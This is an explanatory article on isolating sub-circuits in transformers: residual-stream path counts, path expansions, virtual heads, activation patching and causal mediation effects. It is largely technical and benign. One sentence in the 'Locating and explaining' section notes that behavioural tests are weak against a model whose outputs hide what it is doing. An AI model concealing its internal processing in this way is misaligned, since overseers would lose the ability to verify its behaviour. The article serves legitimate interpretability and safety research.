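# Isolating sub-circuits in neural networks: how residual connections multiply causal paths, and how direct and indirect effects are separated

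## The network as a graph, and what a sub-circuit is

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to explain trained neural networks by examining their internal computations. Much of the work consists of isolating sub-circuits, small parts of a network that each account for one behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject. (Most of the literature just calls them "circuits".) This is hard because modern networks have skip connections, which carry a block's input past the block unchanged. Nearly every part of the network can therefore influence every later part both directly and through the parts in between.

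The word "circuit" comes from work on image recognition. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) studied a vision network called InceptionV1. It proposed that the network's basic units are features, patterns such as a curve or a dog's head that a neuron or combination of neurons responds to, and that the weights between features form circuits. In one example, crude curve detectors in one layer feed better ones in the next, and the strong positive values in the 5×5 grid of weights between two such neurons form the shape of the curve. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) applied the idea to transformers, the networks behind today's language models, starting with toy versions of at most two layers. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) isolated a circuit in a real language model, GPT-2 small. It used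 a coarser definition of a circuit, with whole network components in place of features, and most later work on language models has done the same.

### One token through a transformer

A decoder-only transformer takes a text split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each position, it scores every token that might come next, using only the tokens at that position and before it. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and one MLP block. The example here follows the last token, "to", in the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

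The model starts from two learned vectors, one for the token "to" and one for its position in the text. Their sum is the embedding, a list of 768 numbers, and it is the first value of the residual stream at that position. Each layer then makes two additions to the stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write them like this, with $h_{\ell-1}$ for the stream as it arrives at layer $\ell$:

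$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The term $h_{\ell-1}$ on the right of the first equation is the skip connection around the attention heads, and $h'_\ell$ in the second is the one around the MLP block. At any depth, the stream equals the embedding plus everything that components have added so far, so a later component can remove something only by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons do this. Researchers say that components "read" from the stream and "write" to it, meaning that they take it as input and add their output to it.

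Attention heads are the only parts that move information between positions. A head multiplies the stream at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query, a key and a value. To compute its output at "to", it takes the dot product of the query at "to" with the key at every position up to and including "to", and a softmax turns these products into positive weights that sum to one. The output is the weighted sum of the values, multiplied by a fourth matrix that maps it back to the width of the stream:

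$$\text{output at } t \;=\; \sum_{t' \le t} A_{t,t'}\, W_O W_V\, x_{t'}$$

Here $x_{t'}$ is the stream at position $t'$ and $A_{t,t'}$ is the weight that position $t$ gives to it. Queries and keys affect the output only through $A$, so they determine where the head attends, while values determine what it copies from there. Elhage and colleagues stress that these two functions are separable, which matters for tracing causes. An earlier component can change a later head through the head's query, key or value, so an edge into a head has three possible entry points. If the component acts on the query at "to", it may shift the head's attention from "John" to "Mary" without changing the values available to copy. If it acts on the value at "Mary", the head's attention stays the same but the information it copies from "Mary" changes.

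An MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the stream by a matrix that expands it (typically to four times the width), applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix to shrink the result to the original width. The numbers in the expanded middle layer are the neurons.

The model normalises the stream before each of these steps. It subtracts the mean of the 768 numbers, divides by their spread and applies a learned linear map. The division makes it harder to treat the stream as a plain sum, because the divisor depends on everything in the stream, so changing one component's output slightly rescales the contributions of all the others. The usual remedy is to fold the linear part into the neighbouring matrices and treat the divisor as a constant for the given input. This is an approximation, as Barez and colleagues note.

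After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which produces one score, called a logit, for each token in a vocabulary of about 50,000. A softmax converts the logits into probabilities. Newer models change some components but keep the running sum. For example, several heads share keys and values in Llama 3, and DeepSeek-V3 splits its MLP blocks into many "experts".

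### Nodes, edges and paths

The computational graph has a node for each component, plus one for the embedding and one for the logits, and an edge from one node to another wherever the first's output is part of the second's input. Since each component's input is the sum of everything written before it, each node has an edge to every node downstream. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) point out in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* that these edges are partly a bookkeeping device. The software keeps one running total and never computes a separate link from, say, layer 2 to layer 9. The link is still real, because the total is a sum and we can isolate any term in it.

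For GPT-2 small this gives 158 nodes: 144 heads, 12 MLP blocks, the embedding and the logits. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges, counting the query, key and value inputs of each head separately. Merging the three inputs reduces the count to 11,611 without changing the network's computation.

A path is a chain of edges from one node to another, for instance from the embedding through a head in layer 3 and an MLP block in layer 7 to the logits. The graph has far more paths than edges.

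A sub-circuit is then a subset of the nodes and edges, together with the claim that this subset accounts for some behaviour. To test the claim one has to run the subset on its own, and simply deleting the rest tends to break the model for uninteresting reasons. Hanna and colleagues instead run the network on two prompts, a clean input that shows the behaviour and a matched counterfactual input that differs in the respect under study. They let each edge in the sub-circuit carry its signal from the current run on the clean prompt, and each edge outside it carry its value from the counterfactual prompt. The input to a node $v$ becomes

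$$\sum_{u \to v} \big( i_{uv}\, z_u + (1 - i_{uv})\, z'_u \big)$$

where $z_u$ is the output of node $u$ in the current run, $z'_u$ its output on the counterfactual prompt, and $i_{uv}$ is 1 for an edge in the sub-circuit and 0 otherwise. With every $i$ at 1 this is the ordinary model on the clean prompt, and with every $i$ at 0 it is the ordinary model on the counterfactual one. A sub-circuit is faithful to the extent that the network still behaves as the full network does when everything outside the sub-circuit is ablated in this or some similar way, that is, stripped of its information about the clean prompt.

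Wang and colleagues instead selected nodes, kept all the connections among them, and replaced the output of each excluded node with its average over many counterfactual prompts. So "the circuit" for a behaviour may mean a set of nodes in one paper and a set of edges in another, and the two are not directly comparable.

### What counts as a unit

The network's structure doesn't determine what counts as a node. Treating each layer as a node makes the graph too coarse to be of much use, so heads and MLP blocks are the common choice. Each component can also have a separate node at every token position. Wang and colleagues did this, and they describe their sub-circuit of 26 heads as 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a position. Another option is to treat each MLP neuron as a node, which adds about 37,000 nodes in GPT-2 small.

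Neurons are awkward to use as the lowest-level nodes of the graph because many are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues found one in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They worried that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 different links and can't be interpreted. This problem led to interest in learned features, which are directions in the network's activations. Researchers train a second model to pick out these directions, hoping that each has a single meaning. Features are clearer, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the nodes of a feature graph depend on how the interpreter trained the second model, whereas the architecture supplies the neurons.

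The choice of nodes greatly affected how much sub-circuits overlapped across prompts in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026). Li and Subramani extracted sub-circuits for six tasks in five models, once with heads and MLP blocks as nodes (234 to 1,188 per model) and once with MLP neurons (229,376 to 350,208). For each prompt, they kept the 10% of nodes with the highest estimated importance and measured what share of these were selected for at least half of the task's prompts. The median share was between 78% and 89% for heads and MLP blocks, depending on how they estimated importance, and about 4% for neurons.

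The coarse graph, whose nodes are whole components, gives stable sub-circuits, but they reveal little about the particular task. Disabling a task's own component-level sub-circuit hurt accuracy on that task only slightly more than disabling another task's did, by 0.7 percentage points under one scoring method and 5.4 under the other. Largely the same MLP blocks turned up whatever the task. Neuron-level sub-circuits were far more specific to their task, but they changed from prompt to prompt. Li and Subramani have preliminary evidence that learned features face the same trade-off.

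### The standard test case

Most methods in this field have been tested on indirect object identification (IOI), a task Wang and colleagues introduced. In the prompt above, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the plausible wrong one is "John", the subject. A simple way to solve the task is to list the names, remove any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Wang and colleagues generated their prompts from 15 templates, filling in names, places and objects at random and using only single-token names.

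The IOI task is attractive mostly for practical reasons. According to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), its one-token answers are easy to score, its templates vary in controlled ways, and there is a body of earlier findings to compare with. It is also one of the few tasks GPT-2 small can do. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tested the model on their benchmark's tasks, and it got 92% of IOI prompts right, 6% of simple multiple-choice questions and none of the addition problems.

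The usual measure is the logit difference, here the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". Under the softmax, this equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. Wang and colleagues measured an average of 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, which makes "Mary" roughly 35 times as probable as "John", and the model preferred the right name in 99.3% of cases. The average probability of the right name was only 49%, since many other words can follow "gave a drink to". The logit difference ignores those words, as well as any component that raises both logits equally, such as one that signals that some name should come next. This helps isolate the choice between the names, but the resulting sub-circuit explains only that choice, not everything the model does to complete the sentence.

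The counterfactual prompt narrows the task in the same way. Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Anna and Peter went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", so that no name repeats and none is the obvious answer. Hanna and colleagues changed only the second "John" to a third name such as "Sally", which leaves "Mary" and "John" about equally likely. Whatever the clean and counterfactual prompts share (the grammar, the store, the act of giving) produces much the same signal in both, so swapping one for the other cannot reveal it. Mueller and colleagues conclude that the counterfactual input to a large extent defines the task. They note that swapping a name for a random one turns the task into choosing the right name over a random name, which is a different task from producing the right name in the first place.

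### Locating and explaining

Researchers most often give safety as their reason for isolating sub-circuits. Barez and colleagues argue that behavioural tests can show that a model has an ability but never that it lacks one, and that these tests are weak against a model whose outputs hide what it is doing. Knowing the mechanism might also help people predict where a model will fail. Wang and colleagues tested this using their sub-circuit, which depends on noticing which name occurs twice. They wrote prompts in which both names occur twice, by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away. The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% on ordinary prompts. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, it did so 0.4% of the time. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have thought of these prompts without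 knowing about the sub-circuit.

That prediction came from an account of what the 26 heads compute, which is a separate achievement from identifying them. Conmy and colleagues describe the usual workflow as choosing a behaviour and a measure, choosing the units, and then removing every connection the behaviour doesn't need. They automated the removal, which produces a sub-circuit, but people still have to work out what each node contributes. Their example is the prompt "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small continues with a number above 17. Intervening on components showed that the behaviour depends on attention heads that pick up the starting year and on MLP blocks in late layers. The researchers had to study those blocks further to learn that they raise the scores of all the years after 17.

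Barez and colleagues warn that correctly identifying and causally testing a mechanism may not be enough to change the behaviour reliably, in part because other components can make up for the altered one.

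## How skip connections multiply the paths

In a network without skip connections, such as the image-recognition networks AlexNet and VGG, each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. With an input $x$ and three layers, the output is $f_3(f_2(f_1(x)))$, so at the level of whole layers there is a single route through the network. Individual neurons form many routes, but each one passes through every layer.

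A residual network adds each block's output to its input, so that $y_i = y_{i-1} + f_i(y_{i-1})$. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, worked out what this does to the routes by substituting the equation into itself. For three blocks, starting from $y_0 = x$:

$$\begin{aligned} y_1 &= x + f_1(x) \\ y_2 &= x + f_1(x) + f_2\big(x + f_1(x)\big) \\ y_3 &= x + f_1(x) + f_2\big(x + f_1(x)\big) + f_3\Big(x + f_1(x) + f_2\big(x + f_1(x)\big)\Big) \end{aligned}$$

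The input $x$ appears eight times in the last line, and each appearance starts one path. The first path skips all three blocks, and the last goes through all three. Since a signal can either enter or skip each block, $n$ blocks give $2^n$ paths. This is the unrolled view of a residual network (Veit and colleagues say "unraveled"). Although $f_1$ appears four times in it, each appearance refers to the same block with the same weights. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) turns this idea into a method by copying the graph into a tree, in which each path has its own copy of the input.

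### Counting edges and paths

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained a two-layer transformer with one attention block and one MLP block per layer. Its graph has six nodes: the input, the four blocks and the final readout. Each node has an edge to every later one, which makes 15 edges, or 23 if the query, key and value inputs count separately. There are $2^4 = 16$ paths from input to readout. The graph is small enough to test exhaustively, and Gibson and colleagues ablated each edge in turn.

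For a larger model with $B$ layers and $H$ heads per layer, Wei, Dunbar and Penn (2026), in *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, give the number of edges as

$$\underbrace{(H+1)B + 1}_{\text{into the logits}} \;+\; \sum_{i=0}^{B-1} \Big\{ \underbrace{3H\,[(H+1)i + 1]}_{\text{into the heads of layer } i} + \underbrace{(H+1)i + 1 + H}_{\text{into its MLP block}} \Big\}$$

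The embedding and every component in earlier layers each send three edges to an attention head, one each for its query, key and value. An MLP block receives one edge from each of these sources and one from each head in its own layer. With 12 layers and 12 heads per layer, there are 31,320 edges into the heads, 1,014 into the MLP blocks and 157 into the final output, which add up to the 32,491 edges that Hanna and colleagues reported for GPT-2 small. Counting each head's query, key and value edges from the same source as one edge reduces the total to 11,611.

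At each layer, a path can go through one of the 12 heads or skip them all, which gives 13 options, and then go through the MLP block or skip it, which gives 2. Over twelve layers, that makes $(13 \times 2)^{12}$, or about $9.5 \times 10^{16}$ paths. If we also distinguish paths by whether they enter a head through its query, key or value, the number rises to $(37 \times 2)^{12}$, or about $2.7 \times 10^{22}$.

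The number of edges grows roughly with the square of the depth, while the number of paths grows exponentially. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) gives 3.88 million edges for CodeLlama-13B, a code-writing model with 40 layers of 40 heads each. The table applies the two formulas to four networks, one of them hypothetical.

| Network | Layers | Heads per layer | Edges (queries, keys and values separate) | Paths (not separate) |
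|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model of Gibson and colleagues | 2 | 1 | 23 | 16 |
| GPT-2 small | 12 | 12 | 32,491 | $9.5 \times 10^{16}$ |
| GPT-2 small with twice the layers | 24 | 12 | 134,245 | $9.1 \times 10^{33}$ |
| CodeLlama-13B | 40 | 40 | 3.88 million | $3.6 \times 10^{76}$ |

All of these counts treat a component as one node across all token positions. Giving it a separate node at each position makes the graph much larger and its size dependent on prompt length. On IOI prompts, *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) counts about 590,000 edges for GPT-2 small and 25.7 million for Llama-3-8B.

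Few of these edges seem to matter for any one behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) describes repeated searches, each with different settings, for the sub-circuit that GPT-2 small uses to complete years ("The war lasted from 1517 to 15"). Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of the results, and only seven appeared in more than 80% of them.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), edges that bypass at least one layer made up 62.2% of the sub-circuits' edges in Pythia-70m, a six-layer language model, and 88.7% in the 24-layer Pythia-410m. This is roughly what chance would give, because 67% of all pairs of layers in a six-layer network are non-adjacent, and 92% in a 24-layer one. The edges are therefore not particularly concentrated between neighbouring layers, and a search limited to adjacent layers would miss most of them.

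Some long edges matter less than others. Wei and colleagues searched for sub-circuits in HuBERT, a speech model, after cutting every edge into a head's query, key or value that came from further back than the previous layer. Accuracy at recognising spoken keywords hardly changed (91.4% before, 91.1% after). When they also cut the long edges into MLP blocks, accuracy fell to 70.1%.

### Deleting and reordering blocks

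Veit and colleagues tested whether the many paths depend on one another by removing parts of trained image classifiers. They trained a main network of 54 residual blocks (110 layers) on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and a 15-layer VGG network for comparison. Removing any one layer of VGG reduced its performance to chance. Removing one residual block but keeping its skip connection made no noticeable difference, except for the few blocks that also shrink the image, where it reduced performance modestly. In the unrolled view, removing a block destroys only the half of the paths that run through it, while removing a VGG layer destroys that network's only path.

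Veit and colleagues then removed several blocks at once. The error rose smoothly with the number removed, from about 6% for the intact network to about 20% with ten blocks gone. With 20 gone, performance collapsed. Removing ten blocks leaves $2^{44}$ of the $2^{54}$ paths, or about one in a thousand. They put it at roughly one in a million, which must be a slip. Swapping random pairs of blocks also raised the error smoothly, even though it put late processing steps before early ones. The paper's title compares the network to an ensemble, which averages the predictions of separate models and also degrades gradually as it loses members.

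Paths also differ in length. One path goes through all 54 blocks, and 54 paths go through exactly one block. The lengths follow a binomial distribution centred on 27, and more than 95% of paths pass through 19 to 35 blocks. Deleting blocks mainly destroys long paths. When $d$ of $n$ blocks are deleted, the share of paths of length $x$ that survive is $\binom{n-d}{x} / \binom{n}{x}$. After ten deletions from 54, 34% of the five-block paths survive, along with 10% of the ten-block paths and 0.04% of the 27-block paths.

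To see which path lengths matter in training, Veit and colleagues measured the gradient, which a training algorithm uses to adjust the weights. They picked $k$ blocks at random, sent the gradient backwards through those blocks and through the skip connections of all the others, and recorded how much reached the input. This amount shrank roughly exponentially with $k$. They multiplied it by the number of paths of each length and found that almost all of the gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45% of all paths. They then trained a new network using only 23 randomly chosen blocks for each batch of images, so that it learned mostly from short paths. Its error was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for normal training, a difference that was not statistically significant.

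These results come from image classifiers from 2016, and the gradient measurements are about training, so they don't show which paths produce a given prediction in a finished network. The deletion experiments are also weaker evidence that the paths are independent than they look. Removing a block changes the input of every later block, so the surviving paths don't keep their old values, and later components may partly make up for the loss (self-repair).

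### When the output is a sum over paths

In a simplified kind of transformer, the output is a sum with one term per path. Elhage and colleagues studied models with attention heads but no MLP blocks, and left out normalisation. Attention is still nonlinear because of its softmax, but you can run the model once to record every head's attention weights, then run it again with those weights held fixed. In the second run, every head just multiplies its input by fixed numbers, so the logits are a linear function of the tokens.

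In a one-layer model of this kind, write $e_t$ for a vector that marks which token is at position $t$, $W_E$ for the embedding matrix and $W_U$ for the unembedding matrix. The logits at position $t$ are

$$W_U \Big( W_E\, e_t + \sum_h \sum_{t' \le t} A^h_{t,t'}\, W^h_O W^h_V W_E\, e_{t'} \Big) \;=\; W_U W_E\, e_t \;+\; \sum_h \sum_{t' \le t} A^h_{t,t'}\, W_U W^h_O W^h_V W_E\, e_{t'}$$

The right-hand side is the path expansion. Its first term is the direct path from embedding to logits. This path depends only on the current token, so it can only capture which tokens tend to follow that token, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Each other term is the path through one head.

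Because the terms are separate, one can identify some of the model's mistakes from its weights. In a head's term, the attention weight depends on the earlier token and the current one, while the matrix product depends on the earlier token and the predicted one, so neither depends on all three. A head that makes "mind" more likely in "keep … in mind" and "bay" more likely in "keep … at bay" must therefore also promote "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their one-layer models.

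With two layers, the expansion multiplies out a product:

$$W_U \Big( I + \sum_{h_2} h_2 \Big) \Big( I + \sum_{h_1} h_1 \Big) W_E$$

Here $I$ is the skip connection, and $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the heads of the first and second layers, each now a linear map. If each layer has 12 heads, there is one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 through two, for a total of $13^2 = 169$.

### Virtual weights and virtual heads

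The same linearity lets us connect two distant components directly. Every component writes to the stream through an output matrix and reads from it through an input matrix. If $W_O$ is the output matrix of an early component and $W_I$ is the input matrix of a later one, the product $W_I W_O$ describes how the later component reads what the earlier one wrote, however many layers lie between them. Elhage and colleagues call these products virtual weights. They aren't stored in the model, but they connect distant components in the same way that ordinary weights connect neighbouring layers in a network without skip connections.

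When the later component is a head, the connection can run through its query, key or value, which Elhage and colleagues call Q-, K- and V-composition. In V-composition, the later head copies information that the earlier head has already moved. The pair then behaves like an extra "virtual attention head", whose attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns, $A^{h_2} A^{h_1}$, and whose weight matrix is the product of their weight matrices. For example, two heads that each attend one token back make a virtual head that attends two tokens back. A head that finds the subject of a clause and a head that finds the previous clause could together find the subject of the previous clause.

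The number of real heads grows in proportion to the number of layers, but the number of virtual heads made from pairs grows with the square of the layer count, and the number made from triples grows with the cube. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which can form 9,504 pairs and 380,160 triples.

Q- and K-composition instead change where the later head attends. The standard example is the induction head, which continues a pattern from earlier in the text. If "Durs" was followed by "ley", then at the next "Durs" an induction head attends to the old "ley" and raises the score for "ley" as the next token. It finds the old "ley" because a head in an earlier layer has written into each position which token came just before it, and the induction head uses this information in its keys.

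Elhage and colleagues measured how strongly each pair of heads in a two-layer model composes by comparing the size of the product of their matrices with the sizes of the matrices themselves. They first reported that all the significant composition involved a single first-layer head and occurred only through keys. They later found a bug in their software, and the corrected figures still show that connection, but two of the induction heads also use another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens.

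### Measuring paths by order

Nobody can test $13^{12}$ terms one at a time, which is what the expansion would give for a model with GPT-2 small's heads and no MLP blocks. But Elhage and colleagues found a cheap way to measure how much all paths through a given number of heads contribute together. The model has to be run repeatedly on the same text:

1. Run it normally and save every attention pattern.
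2. Run it with those patterns held fixed. Let each head compute its output and save it, but add zero to the stream instead. Only the direct path now reaches the logits. Record the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text.
3. Run it again with the patterns fixed. Save each head's new output, but add to the stream the output saved in the previous run. Record the loss, and repeat this step.

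In the second run, every head receives only the embedding, so the saved head outputs are exactly the single-head terms. The third run adds these terms to the stream, so its logits contain the direct path and all paths through one head. Its heads read a stream that contains the single-head terms, so their saved outputs include paths through two heads, which reach the logits in the fourth run. The drop in loss from each run to the next is the benefit of including paths through one more head. A 12-layer model needs 14 runs.

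In the two-layer model, most of the effect came from second-layer heads acting singly, and paths through two heads added little. Elhage and colleagues suspect that such virtual heads matter more in larger models. The method fixes attention patterns at their normal values, so the connection through the keys that induction heads depend on stays intact in every run, and its effect isn't measured. A small two-head term therefore shows only that V-composition contributes little.

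*Attention is Not All You Need* (2021) had already used a similar decomposition to study single paths. The researchers trained transformers on three tasks, including sorting eight letters, and then computed the output of randomly chosen paths on their own. Short paths did best, and long ones did little better than guessing. But this tested each path alone, and a path that is useless by itself might still supply something another path needs.

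### Why the sum fails in general

The expansion stops working as soon as a model has MLP blocks. Take a block $f$ followed by a block $g$, each with a skip connection. The output is

$$x + f(x) + g(x + f(x))$$

If $g$ were linear, the last term would split into $g(x) + g(f(x))$, with one piece for the path that skips $f$ and one for the path that goes through it. But MLP blocks are nonlinear. Suppose $g$ outputs zero for inputs up to 1.5 and, for larger inputs, the amount by which they exceed 1.5. If $x$ and $f(x)$ are both 1, then $g(x + f(x))$ is 0.5, while $g(x)$ and $g(f(x))$ are both zero. The 0.5 appears only when $g$ receives the two signals together, so it can't be assigned to either path alone.

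This is an easy mistake to make. In an online discussion among interpretability researchers, one proposed writing any transformer's output as the input, plus every component applied to it, plus every chain of two components, and so on. Another at first agreed that this was just the usual graph of components in a different notation. A third pointed out that the sum doesn't hold because the components are nonlinear, and the first accepted the correction. The residual stream itself is still a plain sum, which is why we can treat edges separately. We can also unroll the network into a tree of paths, but the output isn't the sum of the branches.

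There are correct expansions, but their terms are not simple chains of blocks. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, multiply each block's output by a small number $\lambda$ and obtain, for $n$ blocks $F_1, \dots, F_n$,

$$z + \lambda \sum_i F_i(z) + \lambda^2 \sum_{i<j} F'_j(z)\, F_i(z) + \dots$$

The term for two blocks contains $F'_j(z)$, the derivative of the later block at the original input, instead of the $F_j(F_i(z))$ in the naive version, so it measures how sensitive the later block is to a small change made by the earlier one. Terms for three or more blocks involve higher derivatives and are much harder to interpret. Dherin and Munn accept the comparison with an ensemble but call it inexact because the paths share their weights.

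They also argue that deep residual networks have needed normalisation because $2^n$ contributions can make the output grow out of control as layers are added. Multiplying each block's output by $1/n$ let them train networks thousands of layers deep without normalisation, and multiplying by $1/\sqrt{n}$ gave better accuracy.

In *Do ResNets Route?*, Yan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how badly the naive sum fails. They ran ResNet-18, an image classifier with eight residual blocks, with all 256 combinations of blocks switched on or off. Adding up the outputs gave logits about 79 times too large. For ResNet-34, which has 16 blocks, the factor was 18,852. Some overshoot is unavoidable when adding hundreds of complete outputs, but averaging them didn't work either. The average picked the same class as the real ResNet-18 for only 0.6% of images.

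A set of interaction terms does add up exactly. The term for a set of blocks is the effect of switching them all on, minus the terms for every smaller set within it. In the two-block example, the joint term for $f$ and $g$ is $g(x + f(x)) - g(x)$, the change that $f$ causes in the output of $g$. When $f(x)$ is small, this is close to Dherin and Munn's derivative term.

Measured by squared size, the interactions in ResNet-18 were concentrated in groups of about five of its eight blocks, and in ResNet-34 in groups of about ten of its 16. Groups of up to three blocks accounted for only about 14% of the total in ResNet-18. Yan and colleagues measured how blocks jointly determine the output, while Veit and colleagues measured gradients during training, so these figures need not conflict with the short paths Veit and colleagues found. The new figures also have a weakness, since most of the 256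 combinations are heavily damaged networks that were never trained to run that way. Shrinking every block's output made the interactions simpler, as the theory predicts, but it also changed the model so much that at half strength, ResNet-18 agreed with its normal prediction on only 5% of images.

Even where everything else is linear, normalisation stops the paths from being independent, because removing one changes the divisor and so rescales all the others. Elhage and colleagues treat the division as a variable weight on every path through that point. Paths through different layers are divided by different amounts, so their sizes are hard to compare. Holding the divisors and the other nonlinear steps fixed makes the output a sum over paths again, but only for a substitute model built around a particular input.

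Large terms can cancel even when the sum is exact. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) divides the gradient at a middle layer of ViT-B/16, an image-recognition transformer, among four groups of paths: those that bypass the next components, those through attention only, those through the MLP only, and those through both. The four contributions were similar in size, but the last strongly opposed the other three. In ResNet-18, two groups contributed nearly all of the gradient, and their contributions pointed in the same direction.

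## Total, direct and indirect effects of one component

Researchers measure a component's contribution by changing its output and recording how the logits change. They can't just add up the paths that run through the component, because a real transformer's output isn't a sum over paths. The measured effect depends on what they replace the component's output with and on whether they let later components change in response.

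### Activation patching

The standard method is activation patching. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it by looking for the parts of a model that recall where the Colosseum is:

1. Choose two prompts that differ in the fact of interest, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and save the components' outputs.
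3. Run it on the Colosseum prompt, but overwrite one component's output with the saved one.
4. Record how the logits of "Rome" and "Paris" change.
5. Repeat for the other components.

In step 3, every component after the overwritten one runs as usual, but on a residual stream that contains the new value, so its output may change too. The change therefore reaches the logits along every path from the overwritten component. A head in the ninth of GPT-2 small's 12 layers has $2 \times 26^3 = 35{,}152$ such paths, and patching measures their combined result as a single number, the component's total effect.

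### What to put in the component's place

The simplest way to remove a component's contribution is to replace its output with zero, but Li and Subramani point out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. A head might add nearly the same vector to the stream on every prompt. Later components would have learned to work with that vector, so removing it could disrupt them even if the head has nothing to do with the task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) compared zero ablation with mean ablation, which inserts the component's average output over a set of reference prompts. Zero ablation required keeping more components to maintain good performance.

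Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average across prompts. This preserves whatever the component writes on every prompt, but the average may be a value that no actual prompt produces. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses gradient descent to find the constant replacement that harms the model least, which makes it harder to attribute the remaining damage to a badly chosen value.

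Heimersheim and Nanda recommend taking the replacement value from a counterfactual prompt. The component produces this value when the model runs on that prompt, and the value differs from the original only because the prompts differ.

Some earlier work made the second prompt automatically by adding random noise to the embeddings of the key tokens. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this method with replacing the key tokens with other real tokens. Their noise had three times the standard deviation of the embeddings. The noise method is sensitive to the noise level, because the model can still recover the right answer when the noise is slightly weaker.

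### Which prompt to start from

Patching can go in either direction. Noising runs the model on the clean prompt but gives one component its value from the counterfactual prompt, which tests whether the component is necessary for the behaviour. Denoising runs the model on the counterfactual prompt but gives one component its value from the clean prompt, which tests whether that component is enough to restore the behaviour.

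Heimersheim and Nanda stress that noising and denoising are not symmetric. If component C responds only when A and B both carry the right signal, noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising identifies both. Denoising A alone does not restore the behaviour, because B still has its counterfactual value. If either signal is enough, denoising A or B restores the behaviour, but noising A alone does not break it, because B still carries the signal.

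They also describe a made-up circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the two words together. If the counterfactual prompts consist of random words, noising shows that the embeddings, the head and the neuron all matter. Denoising picks out only the neuron, because its saved output already reflects clean versions of everything before it.

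Denoising can also give misleading results when the counterfactual prompt favours the wrong answer. Any patch that simply damages the model will make that answer less probable and raise the logit difference, as a real recovery would.

### Pearl's definitions

The formal definitions come from research on causal inference. The computer scientist Judea Pearl set them out in *Direct and Indirect Effects* (2001), using the example of a drug that gives patients headaches. The patients take aspirin, which may affect the disease itself or change how well the drug works. Let $X$ be the treatment, $Z$ the aspirin intake and $Y$ the outcome. For a patient $u$, $Y_x(u)$ is the outcome if we set the treatment to $x$, and $Z_x(u)$ is the amount of aspirin the patient would then take. The effects of changing the treatment from a reference value $x^*$ to $x$ are

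$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total:} \quad & Y_x(u) - Y_{x^*}(u) \\
\text{controlled direct:} \quad & Y_{x,z}(u) - Y_{x^*,z}(u) \\
\text{natural direct:} \quad & Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}(u)}(u) - Y_{x^*}(u) \\
\text{natural indirect:} \quad & Y_{x^*,\,Z_x(u)}(u) - Y_{x^*}(u)
\end{aligned}$$

For the controlled direct effect, the experimenter fixes aspirin intake at a chosen level $z$. The natural effects contain one counterfactual inside another. In the natural direct effect, the patient gets the drug but takes only as much aspirin as they would have taken without the drug. In the natural indirect effect, the patient doesn't get the drug but takes as much aspirin as they would have taken with the drug. There is no controlled indirect effect, because holding other variables constant can't block the direct link from $X$ to $Y$.

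In medicine the natural effects are hard to measure, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues point out in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (2020) that neural networks don't have this problem, because we can run a model on the same text as often as we like, under any intervention.

To apply the definitions to a component, let $X$ be its output, $Z$ the outputs of all later components and $Y$ the logit difference. Each effect is then the difference between two runs on the same prompt:

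| Effect | Component's output | Later components | Run to subtract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | Replacement | Recompute | Ordinary run |
| Controlled direct | Replacement | Set to chosen values $z$ | Old output, same $z$ |
| Natural direct | Replacement | Keep their values from the ordinary run | Ordinary run |
| Natural indirect | Old value | Take their values from the total-effect run | Ordinary run |

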